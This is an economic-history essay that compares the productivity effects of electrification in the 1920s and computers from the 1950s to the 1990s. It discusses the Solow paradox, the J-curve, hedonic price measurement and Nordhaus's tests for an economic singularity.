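David did not think electricity alone had caused the productivity boom. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, a later paper he wrote with Gavin Wright, describes more than 25 years in which manufacturing's total factor productivity grew by less than 1 per cent a year, followed by growth of about 6 per cent a year in 1919–29. They call the surge the culmination of the dynamo's spread, but also stress the labour market of the 1920s, when the end of mass immigration and higher real wages gave managers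 a stronger reason to reorganise work.

### How much of the boom belonged to electricity?

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, repeated David's test with better data. They rebuilt American productivity estimates for 38 industries between 1899 and 1941, adjusting for workers' rising education. For each manufacturing industry, they compared total factor productivity growth in 1919–29 with growth in 1899–1919, and related the change to the growth of motor horsepower per hour worked. Productivity growth sped up more in the 1920s in industries where motor horsepower per hour grew faster. In the 1930s the relationship was no longer statistically detectable.

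They found a much smaller effect than David did. Spillovers from electrification in manufacturing added 0.16 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the private economy during the 1920s, and efficiency gains in the electrical industries added another 0.07 points. The total, 0.23 points, was about 14 per cent of the economy's 1.63 per cent annual growth. Since manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, the 0.16 points correspond to roughly 0.6 points a year within manufacturing, a quarter of what David's calculation implies.

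Crafts was in effect revising his own 2001 estimate. Replacing its spillovers with the new figure of 0.16 would cut electricity's contribution to labour productivity growth in the 1920s from 0.98 percentage points a year to about 0.44, which is still slightly more than steam's contribution at its peak in Britain.

The difference comes partly from the choice of starting point. David compared the 1920s with 1909–19, a decade that included the First World War and in which productivity fell in many industries. Bakker and colleagues report that in the six industries where productivity growth had dropped most sharply in that decade, it rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points in the 1920s. Some of David's 5-point acceleration was therefore probably recovery. Using 1899–1919 as the baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

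The smaller estimate has weaknesses too, and Bakker and colleagues advise caution because there is no agreed method of measuring spillovers. The estimate comes from comparing more electrified industries with less electrified ones, so it would miss any gain that cheap motors brought to every industry equally. It also leaves out electricity's effect on shops and offices. The estimate could also be too high. An industry that cut its hours for unrelated reasons would show both higher productivity and more motors per hour worked, and the calculation would count the improvement as an effect of electricity.

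Crocker's reports from 1901 allow a rough check on the newer estimate. Suppose that electrifying a factory raised its output by 25 per cent, and that the gain spread in line with the motors' share of power. That share rose by about 28 percentage points in the 1920s, which would raise manufacturing output by 7 per cent over the decade, or about 0.7 per cent a year. This is close to the 0.6 points implied by the newer estimate. The result may be too low, because many motors installed before 1919 only turned old shafts, and their owners probably gained more when they later switched to unit drive. It may also be too high, because the manufacturers who reported to technical societies were presumably the ones with good results.

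Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, tested the timing of the gains using 156 manufacturing industries in large American urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Early electricity was expensive to transmit over long distances, so counties near hydroelectric plants got cheap electricity, and industries that already used a lot of power had the most to gain from it. They therefore tested whether the productivity gap between these industries and others widened more in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than in counties farther away.

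By 1920, labour productivity in an industry with high power use (the 75th percentile) had grown 10 per cent more, relative to one with low use (the 25th percentile), in counties near hydropower than elsewhere. The difference was already visible by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries were also using more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations, with fewer craftsmen and more unskilled workers. So reorganisation did not have to take decades. The same study found long lags, as David had, when it ignored location and compared only industries.

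They argue that the national delay occurred because electricity was not worth much to most manufacturers until cheap power reached them. This fits Devine's finding that in 1899 about 85 per cent of manufacturers' own generating capacity was hydroelectric. It weakens the claim that manufacturers had to learn slowly how to use the technology or wait for old factories to wear out, though it does not contradict David entirely, because he too thought that cheap current mattered. The study measures gaps between places and industries, so it can't show how much electricity added to national growth. But a gap of 10 per cent in twenty years, or about half a percentage point a year, gives some idea of the scale.

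Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, collected records of manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, although the effects on workers were mixed.

Electricity clearly raised productivity in the factories that adopted it, but it probably accounts for less than half of the 1920s boom in manufacturing. The plausible range runs from about an eighth of manufacturing's productivity growth, on the newer estimate, to David's half of the acceleration, though the war-affected starting point makes the upper end hard to defend. Bakker and colleagues credit most of the growth to other strengths of the American economy, such as an educated workforce, industrial research and competition that drove out inefficient firms. The published version of their paper, *The sources of growth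 in a technologically progressive economy* (2019), is milder and describes the "great inventions" of the period, including electricity, as important but less dominant in productivity growth than their predecessors in the British industrial revolution. Any exact division is partly arbitrary, because a better-run firm would have got more from electric motors than a badly run one, and some of its improvements would have been impossible with line shafts in the way.

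### What revenue showed in 1900 and 1910

Extrapolating the census figures back two years suggests that suppliers' income in 1900 was about a third of 1 per cent of national product. Interpolating between 1907 and 1912 gives about 0.6 per cent for private stations in 1910. With a Domar weight of that size, even productivity growth of 10 per cent a year in electricity supply would have added only 0.06 percentage points to national growth. An observer could have correctly concluded that suppliers' own efficiency gains would remain too small to notice. Even in the 1920s the electrical industries contributed only 0.07 percentage points directly. Most of the effect on total factor productivity came through the factories that used electric motors, and suppliers' income was almost no guide to that effect.

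Income growth was no better as a guide to timing. It slowed from 15 to 11 per cent a year roughly a decade before the productivity boom began, much as growth in railway receipts had slowed before the railways' best years. The breakdown by customer was more useful because it showed that electricity was still mainly a lighting business in 1902, which was a good reason not to expect a factory boom soon.

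The share of factory power supplied by electric motors would have been a better indicator than revenue that a change was under way, but it would not have shown when productivity would benefit. The share rose from under 5 to 25 per cent between 1899 and 1909, and a forecast of another 20-point rise would have come close to the actual figure for 1919. Output per hour grew a little more slowly in 1909–19 than in the decade before, though it would have been natural to expect faster growth as motors spread.

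By 1901, when Crocker collected his reports, engineers had a good idea of how large the gains could be, but they too misjudged the timing. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines, but group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926. Fiszbein and colleagues cite writers of 1929 and 1933 who found that energy use in manufacturing had grown more slowly than expected, and much more slowly than in transport.

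The best early evidence of electricity's effect on industry was local. By 1910, industries that used a lot of power and were near hydroelectric plants had been pulling ahead of similar industries elsewhere for a decade, while national averages showed nothing unusual. Comparing the two groups would have shown that factories could reorganise quickly once they had cheap power. The date of a national boom would then have depended mainly on how fast cheap electricity spread, and suppliers' prices and the reach of their lines could have indicated that better than their total revenue.

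## Computers from the 1950s to 1995: large sales and the Solow paradox

In 1951 the Census Bureau received the UNIVAC I, usually counted as the first commercial computer in the United States. In 1960 American businesses spent only about $0.2 billion on computers, or 0.04 per cent of GDP. IBM, which came to dominate the industry, passed $1 billion of annual revenue in 1957, but most of that came from punched-card machines. Expectations were far ahead of sales, and in 1966 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow foresaw "the biggest technological revolution men have known".

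IBM's worldwide revenue grew about 13 per cent a year, from about $7.5 billion in 1970 to $26 billion in 1980 and $50 billion in 1985. Over the next ten years it grew less than 4 per cent a year, to about $72 billion, as personal computers from many manufacturers took over work that had needed IBM's large machines.

Much of IBM's revenue came from abroad, so American businesses' spending on computers is a better measure of how much computers mattered in the American economy. The first and last columns below come from *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994). The dollar amounts and shares of GDP are rough calculations that apply the paper's percentages to total business investment in equipment and buildings.

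| Year | Computers as % of business investment | Spending on computers ($ billion) | Spending as % of GDP | Computers as % of business capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1975 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1980 | 3.5 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1985 | 6.4 | 32 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 6.3 | 36 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1993 | 7.6 | 45 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

In 1992 businesses spent $36.5 billion on computers, and software sales were about $31 billion, together roughly 1 per cent of GDP. Twenty years after the UNIVAC, hardware spending was about 0.3 per cent of GDP. As a share of GDP, this was slightly less than electricity suppliers had earned at the same stage and about an eighth of what British railways had.

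American productivity grew fastest when businesses bought hardly any computers, and its growth slowed as they began to buy many. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, gives labour productivity growth of 2.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1 per cent afterwards, which lengthens the time for output per hour to double from 24 years to 63. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives labour productivity growth of 3.4 per cent a year before 1973 and 1.2 per cent in 1979–97, so the size of the fall depends somewhat on the data and the dates.

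### Solow's remark

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The sentence comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, his review of Stephen Cohen and John Zysman's *Manufacturing Matters* in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to exploit it, but they added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. Everyone felt that there had been a technological revolution, he wrote, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

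Economists have called this the Solow paradox ever since, although it combines two puzzles. One is why heavy spending on computers did not raise productivity growth. The other is why productivity growth had fallen in the first place. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was "a problem, but not a computer problem". Several of the best-known explanations account well for the first puzzle but do not help explain the second.

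### Too small to matter

Oliner and Sichel's simple answer was that computers were not everywhere. Growth accounting requires the share of income that computers earn, which nobody observes, so they calculated what a dollar's worth of computers would have to earn in a year to be worth buying. It had to match the 12.3 per cent return on other business capital and cover the 24.3 per cent of its value that a computer lost each year, mainly through obsolescence. The total was 36.6 cents a year, compared with 15.4 cents for other equipment and buildings.

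Even at that high rate, computers earned on average only 0.6 per cent of business income between 1970 and 1992. The stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grew by 27.6 per cent a year, so the contribution to growth was

0.006 × 27.6 = about 0.16 percentage points a year

Output grew by 2.77 per cent a year over the same period, and capital other than computers contributed one percentage point of that. For computers to contribute as much at their actual rate of growth, they would have had to earn 3.6 per cent of income, six times their actual share. Oliner and Sichel note that computers made up 2 per cent of American business capital in 1993, whereas railways made up about 18 per cent in 1890. Much of the computers' contribution also went on replacing obsolete machines, and after subtracting this, computers added only 0.06 percentage points a year to growth.

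Oliner and Sichel then tried assumptions that favoured computers. If each dollar of measured output from computers came with another dollar that the statistics missed, the contribution would rise to 0.32 points. Including software and the staff who ran the systems gave 0.40 points a year for 1987–93, about twice the figure for hardware alone. Adding telephone equipment, photocopiers and scientific instruments brought the total to about half a point. That is not negligible when output grew by 2.27 per cent a year in 1980–92, but it depends on a much wider definition of the technology than Solow's readers probably had in mind.

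Computers' small share of inputs is the best explanation of why they did so little for growth before the 1990s. It doesn't explain the slowdown, because such a small input could not have caused productivity growth to fall by about one and a half percentage points in the early 1970s. Triplett points out a further limit. Growth accounting treats the spread of computers as firms replacing other inputs with computers as computers got cheaper. That should raise output per hour, since each worker has more capital, even if total factor productivity doesn't change. But output per hour was also growing slowly.

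### Output that nobody could measure

Griliches noted in 1994 that more than 70 per cent of private American investment in computers had gone to trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. Statisticians measure output badly in these industries, and in some of them output is hard even to define. Computers might therefore have raised productivity a good deal without the statistics showing it.

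Triplett agrees that the error probably runs in that direction, and he notes that services made up about 43 per cent of final private purchases in 1996, excluding housing. But he doesn't think the error was big enough to explain the slowdown after 1973. The Boskin Commission, which examined the US consumer price index in the 1990s, estimated that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with about 0.4 points coming from consumer services. If the error had always been that size, it would have lowered measured growth before 1973 as much as afterwards. To explain the slowdown, it would have had to increase abruptly around 1973, and services did not grow nearly fast enough to cause that.

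Better measures of output don't always raise estimated productivity. Triplett cites a study of banking in which more sensible measures of output showed total factor productivity falling, while official figures showed labour productivity rising steeply. Cash machines help show why. A withdrawal from a machine cost the bank about half as much as one from a cashier, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals, in smaller amounts, so the bank saved almost nothing. Customers gained convenience, but banks mostly did not charge for it, so statisticians did not count it. That convenience had limits, since one large bank quickly lost many customers when it tried to push them towards the machines.

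The economist Kevin Stiroh found that total factor productivity growth fell in industries that used more computers. Badly measured services would produce this result, but he found the same in computer-intensive manufacturing such as stone, clay and glass, where output is fairly easy to measure. Mismeasurement probably hid some of computers' effect on productivity, but Triplett guesses that it hid too little to resolve the paradox.

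### Gains that had not arrived yet

David argued in 1990 that computers, like electric motors, would raise productivity only after decades of reorganisation. Triplett doubted the comparison because the price of computing had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, while electricity only began to get cheaper in its fourth decade. Mills kept their water wheels because water remained cheap, but offices soon replaced their mechanical calculators and card sorters with computers. If the most valuable uses of computers came first, later ones would be worth less, and there would be no large productivity gain to wait for.

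Triplett's argument works well against one part of David's explanation, the long life of old equipment. It is weaker against the other part, because a cheap computer does not make an office quicker to redesign. Triplett also thought that electricity had started with new uses and computers with old ones, but early electric motors often did an old job too, turning the same shafts that steam engines had turned.

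Oliner and Sichel quantified David's idea. About 25 per cent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 47 per cent in 1993, close to the halfway point at which factory electrification had begun to raise productivity. They therefore considered a scenario in which the net return on hardware and software rose from 13.4 per cent in 1993 to 49 per cent in 2003. Computing's contribution to growth would then rise from 0.39 to 0.99 percentage points a year. With normal returns, their forecasts for 2003 ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 points.

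They did not believe the higher forecast. If returns had jumped, firms would have rushed to buy computers and the stock would have grown faster, but its growth had dropped from 37 per cent a year in 1980–85 to 18 per cent in 1990–93. This test was sensible, but it did not predict the acceleration in productivity that began in about 1995. With hindsight, the same table contained a hint of it. Growth in real purchases of computers had risen from 13 per cent a year in 1985–90 to 26 per cent in 1990–93, although some of that growth was recovery from the recession of 1990–91. According to a reader's comment on Yoram's *Solow's computer age quote*, Solow told a newspaper in March 2000, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics".

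### Waste, rivalry and miscounted novelty

Another possible explanation is that firms wasted much of the money. Triplett quotes a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42 per cent of their information technology projects before completion, and that about half of all technology projects disappointed the chief executive. The US tax authority lost more than $3 billion on one failed project. Hardware also became obsolete quickly. A personal computer could carry out a third of a million instructions a second in 1978 and 150 million in 1994, so money spent on the older machine soon earned nothing. Users also lost time with every upgrade as they unlearned old commands and learned new ones, and company accounts rarely recorded that time.

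Some computer spending may have helped one firm at the expense of another. Timothy Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul studied the stock market and concluded that better information mostly changed who received the gains without increasing the total. A trading firm could therefore earn a high return on its computers while adding nothing to national output.

It is hard to say how much of this was true of computers in general. Triplett finds the waste explanation troubling because it requires managers to make the same mistake year after year with their own firms' money. He thinks research had produced little more than anecdotes. The explanation is also no guide to the future, since it could mean either that firms would do better once they learned to use computers or that they had already bought too many.

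Triplett gives more weight to the possibility that people misjudged how fast new products were arriving. Many economists in the 1990s believed that new products were arriving faster than ever and that the productivity figures must be wrong. But productivity growth depends on the number of new products relative to the number that already exist. If an economy has 100 products and 10 per cent of them are new each year, it needs 26 new ones a year after a decade and 62 after two decades to keep growing at the same rate. An average American grocery store carried about 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. More products arrived in the second period than in the first, but the range quadrupled before 1972 and only doubled afterwards. This removes one reason for thinking that the slowdown was an illusion, but it is little evidence about the effect of computers themselves.

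### What computers did inside firms

National statistics could not settle whether computers were productive, so Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked at individual companies. Their first large study covered 367 big American firms from 1987 to 1991, with combined sales of nearly $2 trillion in 1991. They compared each firm's output with its staff, computers and other capital, and estimated that a dollar of computers added 81 cents to output in a year. That is more than twice the 36.6 cents that Oliner and Sichel thought it needed to earn for a normal return. But the margin of error ran from about 40 to 120 cents, so the true return might have been nearly normal. When Oliner and Sichel used the 81-cent figure in their own calculation, they found that computers added 0.35 percentage points a year to national growth. Computers could therefore be very profitable for their owners and still barely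 affect the national figures.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt's later study, *Computing Productivity* (2003), compared changes at 527 large firms over periods of different lengths between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, firms that added computers gained about as much as the machines cost, which is what an ordinary investment should earn. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. This growth suggests that firms were also adding other things, such as new procedures and training, which took years to have their full effect. *Beyond computation* argues that computers process symbols of every kind and are not mainly calculating machines, so they affect anything in a firm that involves passing information around.

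Share prices support the same conclusion. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found in 2002 that the stock market valued a firm at up to $11 more for every dollar of computers it owned, with a standard error of about $4. A dollar's worth of computers costs only a dollar to buy, so the rest presumably reflected the software, skills and ways of working that came with them. The premium was highest in firms that had both many computers and a more decentralised organisation. Well-run firms may simply have bought more computers, in which case the extra value would come from good management. The comparison over time is less open to this objection because it looks at changes within firms, but a firm whose management was improving might still have bought computers and become more productive without one causing the other.

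### The productivity J-curve

If firms spend several dollars on reorganisation for every dollar on computers, national statistics will miss most of the investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows that this distorts measured productivity in two stages.

A hypothetical company has 100 workers and sales of $10 million a year, or $100,000 per worker. It moves ten workers to designing a new ordering system, which takes them two years. Sales drop to $9 million a year, so measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent to $90,000. The company still produces $10 million of output a year, but $1 million of that is work on the system, which it keeps and nobody records as output. In the third year the ten workers return to their old jobs and the system adds $0.5 million to sales, raising output per worker to $105,000. Statisticians see a rise of nearly 17 per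 cent in one year with the same staff and equipment, and they credit it to total factor productivity. Much of the rise comes from the workers returning to recorded work, and the rest is the yield on $2 million of capital that the statistics never counted. Over time, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, dipping and then rising above its starting point.

For the whole economy the error in measured total factor productivity growth is

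error = (1 − n) × u × v − n × (i − m)

Here n is unmeasured investment as a share of true output, i is the growth of that investment and m is measured productivity growth. The variable u is the income earned by the unmeasured capital as a share of measured output, and v is the growth of that capital's stock. When firms are increasing this investment quickly, i is large and the second part is larger than the first, so measured productivity growth is too low. Once investment levels off, the stock is still growing and the first part is larger, so measured productivity growth is too high. A technology on which spending has been steady for decades causes little error, as they found for research and development.

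*The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022) uses the stock-market premium to estimate the unmeasured investment. It finds about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer hardware and software, with a standard error of $4, and uses $10 in the calculation. It then estimates that American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. These estimates depend heavily on share prices, which can be wrong for years, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2019 summary reports that the gap for software is still notable with a smaller multiplier. *Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys) uses records of transactions between Belgian businesses instead of share prices, and also finds a J-curve in individual firms.

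The J-curve explains less of Solow's remark than the frequent references to him in the J-curve papers suggest. In the 2019 summary, the gap between official and corrected productivity becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, for both hardware and software, so it can't explain a slowdown that began in 1973 or much of what Solow saw in 1987. The rebound is also mostly a prediction so far, at least for software, where spending was still growing so fast in 2016 that official figures continued to understate productivity growth.

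### What sales showed in 1970 and 1985

In 1970, spending on computers was about 0.3 per cent of GDP. Even if computer makers had raised their productivity by 20 per cent a year, an industry of that size would have added only 0.06 percentage points to annual national growth. An observer who made this calculation would have correctly expected computers to add very little to growth over the next decade. Oliner and Sichel estimate that the use of computers added 0.09 points a year in 1970–79. But the observer could not have predicted the slowdown from this calculation, because the slowdown had other causes.

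Spending on computers rose about fourfold relative to GDP in the ten years to 1985. Another fourfold rise would have taken it to 3 per cent of GDP by 1995, but in 1993 it was only about 0.7 per cent. A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated the growth would have expected computers to dominate business investment within a decade, whereas the level of spending correctly implied a modest effect for the time being.

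Computer spending paused after 1985, about ten years before productivity growth picked up. It fell slightly as a share of GDP while IBM's growth stalled, and a reasonable observer might have concluded that the market was nearly full. Railway receipts and electricity suppliers' income had also slowed before those technologies contributed most to productivity. Computer spending paused partly because prices were falling, so firms could keep adding computing power without spending more. The proportion of workers using a computer rose steadily, from 25 per cent in 1984 to 37 per cent in 1989 and 47 per cent in 1993, and was a better sign of how far the technology had spread. But it also did not show when productivity gains would come. The firm-level comparisons that came closest to showing this needed five to seven years of data, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt's records began only in 1987.

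## Falling computer prices and what revenue leaves out

Between 1985 and 1993, American businesses' spending on computers grew by only about 4 per cent a year, while the computing they bought, adjusted for quality, grew several times as fast. Falling prices account for the difference. If spending grows by 10 per cent a year while the price of a given amount of performance falls by 20 per cent, the amount of computing bought grows by 37.5 per cent a year (1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375). After ten years at these rates, buyers spend 2.6 times as much and get 24 times as much computing. Estimates of the computing bought are only as reliable as the price indexes behind them, and economists have argued about those indexes for decades.

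### Pricing a machine that did not exist last year

Statisticians usually track the price of the same product from one period to the next, which economists call the matched-model method. This works well for products that change little, such as milk. But a new computer may cost the same as last year's model and do twice as much, and the method captures that improvement only if sellers cut the price of the old model when the new one arrives.

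A hedonic index treats a computer as a bundle of features. The statistician collects the prices, speeds and memory sizes of many models sold in different years and fits an equation such as

log price = c + (b × log speed) + (g × log memory) + year effect

Here b is the percentage by which the price rises when a machine is 1 per cent faster, and g is the percentage by which it rises when a machine has 1 per cent more memory. The year effect is the change in price that speed and memory do not explain. Suppose b is 0.6 and g is 0.3, and that $10,000 now buys a machine with twice the speed and twice the memory of last year's $10,000 machine. At last year's prices, the new machine would have cost $10,000 × 2^0.9, or about $18,700. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 46 per cent, although the price paid is the same.

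The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, worked with economists at IBM to develop a hedonic price index for computers and adopted it in December 1985. Until then, the bureau had assumed that computer prices did not change.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured computers' performance directly instead of pricing their features. He found that they had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, and that prices had fallen much faster than official statistics showed. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he wrote that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. A fall that fast would make computing more than a trillion trillion times cheaper, which doesn't fit his earlier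 result. He probably meant that the computing a dollar buys grew by 53 per cent a year, since in *The Progress of Computing* (2001) he had found that computer power grew by 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001. If so, computing improved by a factor of about 46 trillion in total, and the cost of a computation fell by about 35 per cent a year.

### Did prices stop falling in the 2000s?

The official American price index for semiconductors fell rapidly from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s and then almost stopped falling, although microprocessors were still improving quickly. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, attribute the slowdown to the matched-model method, which tracks the price of each chip over time and treats a better chip as a separate product. During the 2000s Intel, the dominant producer, largely stopped cutting a chip's posted price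 as it aged, so the index missed much of the improvement.

The hedonic index built by Byrne and colleagues closely follows the official one until 2004, then falls faster. Between 2008 and 2013 it fell by 43 per cent a year, against 8 per cent for the official index. Over that period, the processing power a dollar could buy rose nearly seventeenfold on their index and by only half on the official one. Economists still disagree about how much chip progress slowed in these years, and Intel's largest customers may not have paid its posted prices. But in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation across different types of chip and cloud services kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s and more slowly after that. This supports Byrne and colleagues' findings for the years they studied.

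The official index for communications equipment seems to have had a similar problem for longer. Byrne and Corrado (2015) built price indexes for 14 types of equipment and found that prices fell by 9.8 per cent a year from 1985 to 2009, while the official index barely changed. A dollar therefore bought about twelve times as much equipment in 2009 as in 1985. They also used the matched-model method, but with much more detailed data on revenue, units and capacity, so the method can work with enough information. According to The Productivity Institute's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software* (2023), current methods have also consistently understated how fast business software prices fall.

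Nordhaus argues that errors in measuring computer prices matter less for national productivity than one might think. If statisticians miss an improvement in the computers an airline uses, the airline will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity will rise. The gain still appears in the national total, but in the wrong industry. The argument applies to purchases by businesses, which he calculates bought 77 per cent of information technology in 2002, with consumers buying the other 23 per cent. It holds for components and services that firms use up in production but is weaker for computers and software. Statisticians count these as investment, which is part of GDP, so errors in their prices also distort measured growth.

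Nordhaus's 2017 draft makes the problem look smaller than it is, even for consumers. Their purchases of information technology are about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and he supposes that statisticians understate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper limit. He gives the effect on national productivity growth as 0.025 points, but 2.5 per cent of 10 is 0.25. That would be a noticeable part of total factor productivity growth, which he says was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14, though he is probably right that the true error is smaller.

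In *ICT Services and Their Prices*, Byrne and Corrado's estimate of the technology industry's contribution to labour productivity growth is substantially larger when they use their own price measures and count the computing that firms buy as a service.

### When cheaper computing brings in less money

Falling prices can raise or reduce sales revenue, depending on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If a technology's quality-adjusted price falls by 20 per cent a year and nothing else changes, the results are as follows.

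| Elasticity | Growth in quantity | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% a year | −11% a year |
| 1.0 | 25% a year | none |
| 1.5 | 40% a year | 12% a year |

The quantity grows in all three cases. Revenue grows only when the elasticity is above 1, because buyers then increase their purchases by more than enough to make up for the lower price.

According to Nordhaus's figures for American consumer spending between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by about 21 per cent a year, and its share of spending grew by nearly 5 per cent a year. The relative price of video equipment fell by 11 per cent a year, and its share shrank by nearly 2 per cent a year. If price were the only influence, the price elasticities of demand would be about 1.2 and 0.85. But price is often not the main influence on spending on a new product. Internet access became only 5 per cent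 cheaper each year, yet its share of spending grew by 25 per cent a year, mostly because households that had never had it were signing up.

Business demand for computers became less responsive to price over time. Nordhaus calculates an elasticity of 1.33 for 1965–89, 1.05 for 1989–2000 and 0.60 for 2000–15, using computers' share of the value of the private capital stock. This matches the history of computer spending, which rose quickly relative to GDP until 1985 and then levelled off. Correcting errors in official prices could not raise the last figure above 1, because the share is measured in current dollars and fell regardless of the price index. A steeper fall in prices would only move the estimate closer to 1.

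### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The same threshold of 1 is central to whether computing could transform economic growth. Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth that keeps accelerating as information technology improves, and he takes growth above 20 per cent a year as the sign that it has arrived. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. If it is below 1, the price of information capital falls faster than its use grows, so its share of costs shrinks and growth eventually depends on labour alone. If it is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of the economy, and because the economy also produces information capital, growth speeds up without limit.

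Even then the acceleration is slow at first. In a simulation with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. Nordhaus therefore looked for early signs of acceleration in American data. The table gives the six tests in his 2017 draft. The figures for information capital are the sum of his shares for information-processing equipment and for intellectual property, which includes software and research.

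| Sign of a coming singularity | American evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1 | Estimates of 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014, depending on method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Well below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income rising | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
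| Capital stock growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | 4.6 per cent in 1960, 9.1 in 1990, 10.1 in 2012 | Weakly positive |
| Unmeasured technology gains raising productivity in other industries | No general acceleration by 2014 | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the recent rate of increase, American capital would reach that share around 2100. Information capital would take about 137 years to reach 80 per cent of the capital stock if it kept growing as it did in 1960–2012, and over 400 years on the more recent trend, because most of that growth came before 1990. Between 1990 and 2012, computers fell from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of the stock, and the increase in information capital came from software and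 research. In the published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021) tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near, but that the tests can give early warning if one approaches.

The fifth test is in effect a revenue test, because it measures information capital at its current cost. Passing it requires firms to spend a growing share of their money on information technology even as it gets cheaper. Revenue growth is therefore better evidence of a future economy-wide effect when prices are falling, and better still when revenue is also growing faster than GDP.

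The tests are more useful as a description of the economy up to about 2015 than as a forecast. One commenter under *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that they depend on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model, though another thought they were some evidence against an early singularity. The model also holds constant how easily machines can replace labour, which may change. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which data and capital reinforce each other and growth becomes unbounded without Nordhaus's assumption that capital readily replaces labour. Other forecasters are much less confident than he is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites his estimate of a century or more alongside one by Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

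### When extra performance is worth little

Quality-adjusted figures can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating how much computers add to output. A personal computer of 1994 could carry out about 450 times as many instructions a second as one of 1978, but it did not let people write letters 450 times faster. If a firm replaces a clerk's computer with one five times as fast at the same price, the firm has five times as much computing by a pure performance measure. But output does not change if the old computer was already fast enough for the clerk's work. Growth accounting then credits the new computer with growth that did not happen and records an equal fall in total factor productivity.

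A hedonic index gives some protection against overstating the value of faster machines, because it values speed by what buyers pay for it. If customers will pay hardly anything extra for a faster machine, the coefficient on speed, b, is small and the index falls only slightly. But b is estimated from buyers who could choose between slow and fast models, so it can be too high for customers who would have been happy with the old speed but could no longer buy it.

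Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, also doubt that the rapid fall in hedonic prices measures how much capital's productivity has risen. In their model, production requires many tasks, all of which must be done, so faster computers help only with the tasks that computers do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

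The effect can be large. Suppose a technology accounts for 2 per cent of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. In their model, an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.02), or about 2 per cent, if the rest of the economy's resources stayed where they were. Multiplying a fixed weight of 2 per cent by quantity growth of 37.5 per cent a year would predict about 0.75 percentage points of extra growth every year, and the total predicted gain would pass the 2 per cent limit within three years.

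They attribute most of the benefit to machines taking over more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines and workers had still improved as they did, 87 per cent of total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

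## The productivity acceleration of 1995 to 2004 and its end

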